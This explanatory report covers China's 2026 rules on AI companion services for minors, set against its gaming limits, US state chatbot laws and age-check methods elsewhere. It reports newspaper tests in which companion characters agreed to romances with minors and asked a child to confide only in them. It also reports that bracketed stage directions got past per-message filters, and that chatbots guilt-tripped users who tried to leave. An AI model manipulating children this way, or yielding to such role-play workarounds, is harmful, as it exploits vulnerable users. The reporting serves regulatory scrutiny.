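The benefits that Barwick and colleagues found can be reconciled with the lack of them in Wang's survey. The standard deviation of students' app use was about 108 hours a month, while perfect compliance with the 2021 rule would have cut a typical high-school student's play by 48 minutes a day, or 24 hours a month. If the effect on grades were proportional, that cut would have raised them by about 8% of a standard deviation. Wang's survey could not have detected a gain that small, and evasion and switching to short video would have made the real one smaller.

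Some benefits would also take years to appear. Learning accumulates, so a slightly better term may lead to a noticeably better exam result several years later. Wang's students were at least 16 and had grown up with games, but the rule might most help children who never form the habit. A child who was 8 when the rule began won't turn 16 until 2029.

A small early gain could also disappear over time if more families lend their identities or if video takes up more of the freed hours. The drop in well-being might fade as teenagers find other things to do, or persist if they have lost their main way of meeting friends.

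These long-run effects will be harder to measure than the first-year effects. Wang could compare minors with 18- and 19-year-olds because the older group had spent little or none of their childhood under the 2021 rule. By 2024, an 18-year-old had lived under it since age 15, and each later group of 18-year-olds will have spent more of its childhood under the rule, making it less useful as a comparison.

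## China's 2026 rules on AI companions

The long-run effects of the gaming limits were still unknown when the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and four other departments issued the 2026 Measures on 10 April. The Measures forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner or relative, but they set no national time limit. A 15-year-old may play online games for only three hours in an ordinary week, but may chat every day with an AI character that is not cast as a partner or relative, for as long as the company and the parents allow.

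Chinese newspapers tested companion apps from just before the Measures took effect in July until mid-September. Most of the apps let the reporters in without an identity check, and those that asked for an identity number did not scan faces. The gaming limits were stricter on both points.

### Which services the Measures cover

The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated all 32 articles of the Measures into Japanese. Article 2 covers AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. This interaction includes care, companionship and support by text, image, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the Measures if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

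That condition makes the exclusions weaker than they look, because they depend on the same phrase as the definition. A homework helper is excluded, but the text does not settle what happens when a child starts confiding in it every night. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, consider "emotional interaction" too abstract to enforce precisely. They suggest looking for four signs:

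- The service keeps up an exchange with the same user over many conversations.
- It adapts its replies to that user's history and preferences.
- Its replies go beyond a task, for example to comfort the user.
- Its main purpose is the relationship, not a task.

They would rewrite the definition around services whose main function or feature is a lasting emotional relationship, without requiring all four signs. Companies could then tell more easily whether the definition covered them. But most general-purpose assistants would be exempt, even when children use them as confidants, as many Australian children do.

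Lawyers also disagree about foreign services. 贾 and 龙 (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, noted that the draft could be read to cover companies serving Chinese users from abroad. The final text keeps the draft's reference to the public in China. But in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the Measures reach offshore providers, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI mention them expressly and the Measures do not. If Latham & Watkins is right, the Measures do not cover children's use of foreign companion apps.

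### What companies owe minors

Article 14 contains most of the protection for minors. It bans "virtual relatives, virtual partners" and similar intimate relationships for everyone under 18. The list is open-ended, so companies must decide whether an AI best friend is too intimate. Children under 14 need the consent of a parent or guardian to use any other human-like service.

Companies must take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting users' privacy. When they identify a minor, they must switch the service to minor mode or take other steps that state rules prescribe, and give the user a way to appeal. Minor mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

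The Measures do not define what counts as an effective measure. Article 12 requires users to register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact, but it does not require companies to check the age against the state register. Latham & Watkins notes that companies must also follow older AI rules, including one that requires them to verify users' real identities. In the newspapers' tests, many apps still asked only for a phone number.

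Other articles protect users of any age. Companies may not flatter users so much that users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must display a pop-up reminding them that they are talking to an AI. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 18 applies this time reminder to everyone, although Sixth Tone describes it as a measure for users who seem addicted. Users can dismiss the reminder and continue, whereas games log minors out.

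If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must step in and contact the guardian or emergency contact. A companion must also stop when the user asks to leave, a rule that addresses the known trick of making users feel guilty for ending a conversation. Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of a Shanghai research centre on AI governance, described foreign research in which chatbots did this, in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

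### Assessments, app stores and fines

A company of any size must assess the safety of a companion service or feature and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. It must do so again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, changes its technology substantially, or may pose a risk to national security or the public interest. Each report must cover how many people use the service, for how long, how old they are and how the company protects minors. Provincial officials review the reports every year and may inspect the company.

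Game companies send the state a record of each player's log-ins, while companion companies send only a summary. A summary protects privacy better but makes it harder for officials to notice when a company undercounts minors. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment has no separate heading for emotional dependence, the harm the Measures are mainly meant to prevent, so dependence would show up only indirectly, for example in figures on time spent.

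App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This is the closest equivalent to the game licence, but it is weaker because companion companies assess themselves, whereas the government approves a game before release.

The fines are low. Where another law already sets a penalty, officials apply that law. Otherwise they start with a warning or an order to correct the problem, and can make the company stop accepting new users. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the company endangered users' lives or health and harm resulted, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (up to about $30,000). The maximum is only twice what the Xiamen game company paid. For a large company, losing the service or its place in the app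 stores would be a far greater threat than the fine.

### Beside the gaming limits

| | Online games since 2021 | Companion services since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for minors | 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays | No national hours, but minor mode must offer time limits |
| Spending by minors | National caps by age | No national caps, but parents can set limits |
| Identifying minors | Name and number checked against the state register | "Effective measures" that the company chooses |
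| Parental consent | Not part of the rule | Required under 14 |
| Banned for minors | Play outside the permitted hour | Virtual partners and relatives at any hour |
| Protection for adults | None | Two-hour reminders and a ban on encouraging dependence |

The regulator kept the basic method of the gaming limits, in which the company identifies minors and then changes the service for them. It dropped the fixed hour of play, which was the easiest part to enforce. To apply the ban on virtual partners, a company has to judge whether the chatbot is acting as a partner in each conversation.

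Some companies have filled the gap by copying the gaming limits. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) found that the companion app Zhumengdao limited minors to 40 minutes a day and to payments of 50 yuan at a time and 200 yuan a month. The payment caps match the state's caps for gamers aged 8 to 15. Another companion app, Xingye, locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A third app combined the same curfew with a two-hour daily limit, according to 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026).

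Zhumengdao's daily limit is the same as Douyin's for children under 14, and the third app's limit adds up to 14 hours a week. The Measures do not require companies to count a child's total time across apps, so a child who used both Zhumengdao and the third app could chat for more than 18 hours a week.

### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Several of the changes it then made directly affect minors.

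| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with human-like AI, with no exclusions | Continuing emotional interaction, with exclusions for tools |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Other companionship for minors | Guardian's consent needed up to 18 | Guardian's consent needed up to 14 |
| Virtual relatives for elderly users | Banned | No ban |
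| After two hours | Prompt to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| User threatens suicide | A person takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and calls a contact |
| Fines | None in the text itself | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The draft would have let a 16-year-old talk to AI characters, including an AI boyfriend, with a parent's consent. The final text bans the relationships that worried the regulator most, such as an AI boyfriend, even if a parent agrees. It lets the same 16-year-old talk to other AI characters without asking a parent.

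Most other changes made compliance easier. The narrower scope addressed Singer and Sheehan's concern about the draft's reach. The final text dropped a requirement that companies have staff ready to take over a suicidal user's conversation, which would have been expensive for a service with millions of users. The draft barred companies from training models on users' conversations without separate consent, while the final text applies that restriction only to sensitive personal information.

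### Why the regulator acted

CGTN (2026) reported that when the Measures came out, an official of the Cyberspace Administration cited concerns about minors' mental well-being, data security and bias, but also saw benefits in education and care for the elderly. Article 6 encourages companies to develop human-like AI for cultural purposes, elderly companionship and child care, which was not in the draft. The government wants children to use some human-like AI, so a general cap on hours would have conflicted with its own policy.

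The rules also have different aims from the gaming limits, which officials introduced to free children's time for study, sleep and exercise. With companions, officials worry about what children learn about other people. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, argued in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (People's Daily, 2026) that adolescents need real relationships to learn to accept disagreement and rejection, and that a chatbot that adapts to them gives them false expectations. A mother told the same newspaper that her young son had lost interest in playing outside and grew angry when an adult warned him that he was standing at the edge of some steps.

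A child could pick up such expectations in an hour a day, which may be another reason the regulator banned a kind of relationship instead of limiting hours. But the evidence for the harm is weaker than the argument. The main Chinese figures come from a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 school pupils in seven provinces, led by Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something was troubling them. According to Just Security, more than 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking to real people. The survey shows that many pupils rely on AI, but not that AI made them withdraw from others.

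The regulator also had Chinese cases to draw on. In April 2023 the AI company MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores over pornographic content. Its product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions, Sixth Tone reported. In June 2025 the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the operator of the app Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors. Dong and Wang cite Chinese media reports that Zhumengdao and similar apps had led a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

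The Measures are part of a wider set of rules. Within a few weeks that spring, ten departments issued procedures for the ethical review of AI, and the Cyberspace Administration consulted on rules for digital humans (段, 王 and colleagues of Han Kun, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

### What legal scholars would change

Besides the definition, Dong and Wang criticise how the Measures decide who is vulnerable. The Measures sort users into minors, adults and the elderly, and ignore mental health. An adult with delusions gets the same protection as any other adult, though the American lawsuits over chatbots include such a case. Dong and Wang propose a risk test, similar to the questionnaire a bank gives an investor, before a user opens an immersive role-play feature. The user would be tested again when their behaviour changes.

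Such a test could also find the lonely teenagers who are most likely to become attached. But companies would have to collect information about the mental state of a very large number of people, and companion companies already hold their users' most private conversations. Dong and Wang recognise this risk and would forbid companies from using the results for advertising or pricing.

Their third criticism concerns who is responsible when a companion app runs on another company's model, as many do. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or person offering a human-like service, but the final text does not define the term. Dong and Wang would place most duties on the company that deals with the user, and hold the model's supplier responsible only if it knew, or should have known, of a harmful use. This seems sensible for minors, since only the app's operator can ask a user's age.

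Yao doubts that pop-ups and a mode for minors are enough to show that a company has done its duty. He would also look at whether the product's design draws users into longer conversations, and whether the company acts once it finds a risk. Xin asks instead how far a company may watch and interrupt its users to protect them. Article 18 already requires companies to notice dependence, which they can hardly do without analysing conversations or patterns of use.

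### The withdrawals of July 2026

The largest AI companies responded by removing companions from their chatbots. Tencent removed the feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba ended theirs on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. Alibaba closed the service on Qianwen (known abroad as Qwen) at once, while ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, before deleting the data from Doubao.

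According to Quartz, these features had let users give a chatbot a lasting identity, such as a romantic partner or a study tutor. The law bans virtual partners only for minors, but adults lost their characters too, with about ten days' notice. Some of those characters were modelled on dead relatives. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qianwen about 166 million. According to Just Security, millions of people had built relationships with custom characters. Closing a side feature probably cost the companies less than checking the age of everyone who used it.

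Children can still talk privately with AI assistants. A 13-year-old who had created a friend on Doubao can discuss the same worries with the ordinary assistant in the same app, though it no longer plays a character. The withdrawals removed the easiest way to start a companion relationship, which was inside an app that children already had for homework.

Several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and began to require identity checks, according to Sixth Tone, which gave no numbers. In the gaming market, by contrast, Tencent kept its young players and spent money on screening them. Of the three companies that withdrew, only ByteDance offered its users its own companion app, Maoxiang, which had loose age checks. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on 15 July, said only that the app "may" ask users to verify their age, according to Just Security.

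### Identity checks on companion apps

On 14 July, the day before the Measures took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) published a test of ten companion apps, *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互*. All ten had a minor mode, but only two had a way to check whether a user was a minor. Most of the others asked only for a phone number and a text-message code, and at least one let the reporter start a romance without an account.

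Two days later, Beijing Daily found that the apps EVE and MoMood required identity checks. EVE had decided to serve only adults. MoMood users who said they were 18 had to enter a name, an identity number and the phone number of an emergency contact. Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao did not require such checks for new users. Some minors wrote online that nothing had changed, while others faced a compulsory check after updating their app.

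By late August, 羊城派 had tested eight apps. Two required an identity number, and six showed a pop-up about minor mode that the user could dismiss with one tap. None of the eight required a face scan. In one app, the youngest age a user could select was 18. A reporter could still open an account in some apps with only a phone number, according to *莫让未成年人迷失于AI情感陪伴* (Fujian Daily, 2026), published in mid-September. The newspapers chose their apps differently, so the results do not establish a reliable trend, but they give no sign that strict checks spread in the first two months.

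Several apps try to identify minors from what they write. Zhumengdao asked for identity details when the Southern Metropolis Daily reporter claimed to be a 12-year-old pupil. Maoxiang warned a user who had mentioned growing taller, but the user could close the warning and keep chatting. Fujian Daily tested an app that asked about age after words such as "doing homework", but a minor could still get past the question. Children can also learn which words to avoid, so this method probably works best on those who are not trying to hide their age.

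The identity checks have the same weakness as those for games. 羊城派 interviewed Zhou Qi, a girl in her last year of junior high school who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She had four accounts. When the app made her verify her identity, she entered her father's, mother's and sister's numbers without their knowledge. The adult accounts had no time limit, and she chatted for two to three hours a day in term and at least five in the holidays. She had spent nearly 300 yuan on monthly passes.

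One girl's case is little evidence of how common this is, but gamers use the same method. Tencent responded to them by using face scans on suspicious accounts. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, suggested to Beijing Daily that companion companies flag accounts that are active mainly after school and during holidays, and ask those users for a face scan.

Minors also have strong reasons to avoid being identified. Those who told an app their real age could not undo this, and they lost characters they had been talking to for a long time. Young gamers who are identified can still play the same game for fewer hours, whereas young companion users can lose the companion altogether.

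### Inside minor mode

The features left in minor mode often resemble study aids. Xingye asked for a guardian's name, identity number and phone number, then offered a small selection of characters, including one set in a library. Zhumengdao let children aged 9 to 15 play a few simulations, such as farming or life in the Tang dynasty. Maoxiang still displayed an English teacher and a physics teacher, but when the Beijing Daily reporter tried to talk to them, the app showed a notice that the function was unavailable in minor mode.

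Other apps allowed the forbidden relationships. None of the ten that Southern Metropolis Daily tested fully blocked intimate role-play in minor mode. A character on Maoxiang agreed to be the user's father and asked the user to confide only in him. On Zhumengdao, a character designed to give compliments hesitated, then agreed to be the reporter's partner and made the reporter promise not to like anyone else.

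Several apps refused the reporter's direct request for a boyfriend. The reporter then typed a stage direction in brackets, saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. The characters accepted this as part of the story and behaved as lovers. The filters checked one message at a time and did not track how the relationship developed.

The newspaper ran these tests just before the Measures took effect, so companies may have fixed some of the faults since. But the problem remained in August, when 羊城派 tested the minor mode of the app with the two-hour limit. An inventor character called the reporter "husband", and the app suggested paid extras three times within 11 exchanges.

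Zhumengdao shows that official pressure can improve some protections and leave others weak. A year after officials summoned it, it was one of the two apps in the July test that checked identity, and the only one that displayed a crisis hotline when the reporter expressed extreme distress, but its characters still agreed to romances with minors.

### Complaints from adults

Adults who kept their companion apps complained that the characters cost more and had become duller, answering with endless questions or waiting silently for the user to act. On a Chinese consumer complaints site, two companion apps had each drawn several hundred complaints, mainly about misleading advertising and pressure to spend. In late July one user wrote that an update had spoiled an app's basic chat and that normal conversation now required a paid "heartbeat" mode. On one app that 羊城派 tested, this mode was free five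 times a day and then cost about 0.02 yuan per use, and a monthly membership cost 25 yuan.

Experts told 羊城派 that the cause was partly the cost of complying with the new rules and partly a flawed business model, since long emotional conversations use a lot of computing power. The business model probably matters more than the users assumed, because Zhou Qi noticed her characters getting worse in the second half of 2025, before the regulator published its draft.

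These complaints could matter for minors. If companies make companions safer by making them duller for everyone, adults have a reason to look for apps with fewer safeguards, and children who use adults' identities may follow.

### Enforcement so far

On 2 September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) reported on the second stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI. Officials and platforms removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. Most of this did not involve AI companions, since the campaign also covered fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and altered versions of classic novels.

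One of the seven groups of cases concerned AI characters. The regulator listed four services, with partly masked names, whose characters had pornographic or otherwise harmful covers, descriptions or conversations. It said companies refusing to correct such faults would face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, but did not say which penalty any of the four had received. The notice did not mention the 2026 Measures, and sexual content was already illegal under older rules. It is therefore evidence that officials police what characters say, but not yet that they punish companies for failing to recognise minors.

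AI companion services sold outside the apps are harder to police. Fujian Daily reported that Fujian's consumer council found "AI lover" services for sale on online platforms at prices from a few yuan to several hundred, including chat sessions, story role-play and top-ups for companion apps. A child could buy one almost as easily as an adult. The Cyberspace Administration relies partly on the app stores of phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi, which have begun to retest apps they already list, but those checks do not cover services sold directly to buyers.

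## Laws and age checks for companion chatbots outside China

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and in October New York passed a second, stricter law. Most of these laws protect minors only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. New York's new law requires companies to establish that a user is an adult before offering the features that make a chatbot feel like a companion.

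Few companies outside China can rely on anything like real-name verification, so they have to estimate ages or ask for documents. Australia has tried this on a large scale for social media, and Britain has done so for pornography and other harmful content. Many children in both countries kept their access, often because nobody had checked their age.

### What American states demand

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve US state laws on companion chatbots. The New York, California and Hawaii laws are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

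Ten of the laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. Companies typically have to take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, avoid rewards that prolong use and stop the chatbot from making minors emotionally dependent on it. They must also give parents tools to manage privacy and screen time. Like China's 2026 Measures, these laws let families decide how many hours minors can spend with a chatbot.

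Most of the laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. But the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, except those for business and other narrow uses, so they could apply to general-purpose assistants. This matters because children have far more personal conversations with assistants than with companions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted.

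| Law | Main protection for minors | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the ten laws that protect minors | Reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulation, plus parental controls | The company knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor |
| Colorado | Similar | The company must also make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age |
| Georgia | Similar | As in Colorado, but only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
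| Connecticut | No companion for minors if it could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions | The company offers the companion to a minor |
| New York, October 2026 | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features | Until the company has determined that the user is an adult |

A company has little reason to check users' ages if its duties depend on knowing that a user is a minor. If it never asks, its records may list a 14-year-old who never mentions school as an adult. A "reason to know" standard is stricter than actual knowledge, since a company could hardly ignore a user who keeps writing about eighth grade. But a court would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

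Penalties come from state officials, private lawsuits or both. California's 2025 law lets users who have suffered harm sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's first companion law. State officials can also use older laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. A month earlier, California had passed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit. An audit could reveal a company's failures to recognise minors, whereas the Chinese rules leave companies to report such failures themselves.

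### New York's second law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the twelve features that companies may not offer to minors include:

- claiming to be human, to be alive or to feel emotions
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user
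- flattering the user or offering personal opinions
- asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- using personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
- encouraging the user to keep the conversations secret or to avoid seeking help

New York's list goes further than China's ban on virtual partners and relatives because it covers any chatbot that claims a personal relationship with a minor. An AI best friend may therefore be legal for a 15-year-old in China but not in New York. The limit on memory also affects ordinary assistants. For example, a homework helper could not use what a pupil told it last week about feeling anxious before exams.

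The law covers any generative AI system that people talk to in natural language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Customer service bots and research or technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so the law almost certainly covers ChatGPT and similar assistants.

The law requires age checks even though it defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the company actually knows to be a minor. A company may offer the twelve features only if the user is not a covered minor and the company has used an approved method to establish this. A company that offers them without checking therefore breaks the law, even if it does not know that a user is a minor. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the age-check requirement in an earlier draft contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. The final text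 kept both, so a court may have to reconcile them.

Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, companies may take a user's word about their age only if the user says they are a minor. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either requires no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

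New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The highest fine under China's 2026 Measures is about $30,000 in total, so a company with many underage users faces a far greater financial threat in New York. But the Chinese regulator can shut down a service more quickly, because New York has to go to court.

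### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the differing state laws, but its two chambers disagree. The House of Representatives passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, including some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

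Senators have also introduced at least three chatbot bills in 2026. The CHATBOT Act, by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. John Curtis and Adam Schiff followed in June with the SAFE KIDS Act, which responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A third bill, by Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would ban romantic interactions between chatbots and children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so state laws face political as well as legal risks.

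### Rules in Australia, Britain and the European Union

In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbot services to check users' ages before exposing them to sexual or other seriously harmful material. The country's best-known limit, which stops children under 16 from holding social media accounts, does not target chatbots. The regulator eSafety enforces both and can seek penalties in court, which reach A$49.5 million for breaches of the social media limit.

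Britain's Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites, and services where users encounter other people's content. An app in which each user talks only to an AI fits these categories poorly, unless it shows pornography or lets users share characters with one another. The government can now close this gap. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes the government's new power to make specified internet services restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features. The government plans to use this power first to ban under-16s from certain social media sites in spring 2027.

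The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also forbids AI systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not require companion apps to check ages, but Italy's privacy regulator has used data protection law for that purpose. In 2025 it fined the developer of the companion app Replika 5 million euros, partly because the app had no effective age check.

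### From a typed birthday to an identity document

The cheapest form of age assurance is to ask users for their date of birth, which identifies only children who tell the truth. Ofcom does not count it among the methods that can be highly effective, and the New York law accepts it only as evidence that someone is a minor. Children have a reason to claim to be adults, but a user who claims to be 13 has no obvious reason to lie.

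Age inference software estimates a user's age from their behaviour, such as when they are active, what they write and how long they have had the account. Most users never notice the check, so it takes adults little effort. Ofcom found that four of the nine social media services it studied relied on inference as their first check. It has serious doubts about how well some of these models work, and concluded that some may have failed to recognise large numbers of children.

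Inferring age also takes time, because the software needs some activity to analyse, and meanwhile the child is already using the service. Ofcom says companies should apply the protections for children to everyone until they have established that a user is an adult. Companion apps collect far more revealing text than most social media services, which may make inference faster, but it also means that companies analyse intimate conversations to guess users' ages.

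Face estimation judges a person's age from a selfie or short video. Most services combine it with liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Face estimation accounted for 68% of completed age checks on the pornography sites Ofcom studied. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leading software misjudged ages on visa photos by about three years on average. An error of that size can easily lead a service to treat a 16-year-old as an adult.

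Many companies therefore use a challenge age. If the law requires users to be 18, the company might set the software to pass only people who look at least 25 and ask everyone else for further proof. This catches more teenagers, but it also sends most adults in their early twenties to a second check. Four of the five social media services that used face estimation when users tried to open adult content had no challenge age.

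An identity document is more precise because it gives an exact date of birth. A company can compare the document's photo with the user's face, which makes a borrowed card less useful than it is to a Chinese gamer whose game company asks only for an ID number. But documents reveal the most about the user, and some adults don't have one. Users seem to prefer less intrusive methods when they have a choice. On one pornography service that offered five methods but not face estimation, 55% of completed checks estimated age from an email address and 24% relied on the user's mobile phone company.

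In a phone company check, the company confirms whether it treats the number as an adult's. Device makers could do something similar for every app. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, proposes a "child flag" that a parent switches on when setting up a phone. Apps and websites would have to check for the flag and block age-restricted content when it is on. The flag would show that the user is a child without revealing the child's name.

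### Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, then phased them out. Teenagers could still use other features, such as creating stories and videos. To check users' ages, the company combined its own age model with checks by outside companies.

OpenAI lets minors use a restricted version of ChatGPT. In January 2026 it began to introduce a model that predicts whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, account age and usage patterns, including the times of day they are active. Suspected minors see less graphic violence and cannot engage in sexual or romantic role-play. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restricted version. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by submitting a selfie to an outside identity company.

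Neither announcement gave an error rate, so it is unclear how many minors either company still treats as adults. A teenager whom Character.AI identifies as a minor loses the main product, like young users of Chinese companion apps who lose their characters, and so has a strong reason to lie about their age or move to another service. A teenager whom OpenAI identifies keeps most of ChatGPT and may not bother to appeal. OpenAI's approach therefore probably identifies minors more reliably, but it also leaves them free to keep confiding in the chatbot.

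### What a 90% check would do

Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its age check flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It flags 90 minors and misses 10. It also flags 45 of the 900 adults, so a third of the 135 people flagged are adults who have to prove their age.

The results depend heavily on who uses the app.

| Minors among 1,000 users | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults challenged | Adults among those flagged |
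|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 25 | 5% |

On an app with few minors, most of the people an age check flags as minors are adults, who will complain, and the company will be tempted to relax the check. The same check rarely flags an adult on an app popular with teenagers, but it misses more children there.

The accuracy of a single check is also a poor guide to how many minors a service will catch, because a child may be able to try again. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. If attempts were independent, a minor with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt would have a 41% chance of passing at least once in five. The real figure would be lower because the child has the same face each time, but better lighting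 or make-up could still change the result.

Some children may never face a check. Under Australia's social media limit, 66% of adolescents reported encountering any form of age verification, according to EducationHQ's *Australia's social media age restrictions showing limited early impact*, and for some of them it only meant typing in an age. If only 66 of the 100 minors face a check that catches 90% of those it tests, the service catches 59 and misses 41.

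### Australia's under-16 limit

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law does not punish children or parents. The regulator, eSafety, considers that it covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. By mid-December the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by March 2026 they had blocked over 300,000 more, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

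These figures overstate the limit's success, because a child can have several accounts, some of which may have been unused. Surveys of families found a much smaller change.

| Survey | Who answered | Children with an account before | Children with an account after |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, January–February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| eSafety, before the limit and March–April 2026 | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 52.4% | 42.1% |

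The parents' survey implies a fall of 37%, which The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) presented as an early success. The children's answers imply a fall of 20%. The surveys covered different ages and dates, but parents also miss some of their children's use. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which reports the children's survey, found that the share of parents unaware of their child's social media use rose from 23% to 33% after the limit began. The children's figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, though some children may have hidden their accounts from researchers too. Howell (2026), in *Is Australian Social Media Age Gating Working*, called the progress remarkably modest even by the parents' figures.

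Use fell even less than account ownership. The share of children who had used at least one restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. About 13% of all children had an account before the limit and none afterwards. About three-quarters of them, or 10% of all children, still used the platforms, for instance by watching YouTube without logging in or using a relative's account. The rest, 3% of all children, had stopped.

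eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it. They could give several reasons.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| Their account gave their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's identity document | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
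| They opened a new account | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country | 7.4% |

Half of them had nothing to evade because platforms had not asked them for proof of age, and children rarely need a parent's help in that case. Chinese gamers who want to evade the limits usually have to borrow a relative's identity. Low evasion in Australia therefore does not mean that Australian families are more law-abiding. If platforms tightened their checks, the share of children who relied on parents, borrowed documents and VPNs would probably rise.

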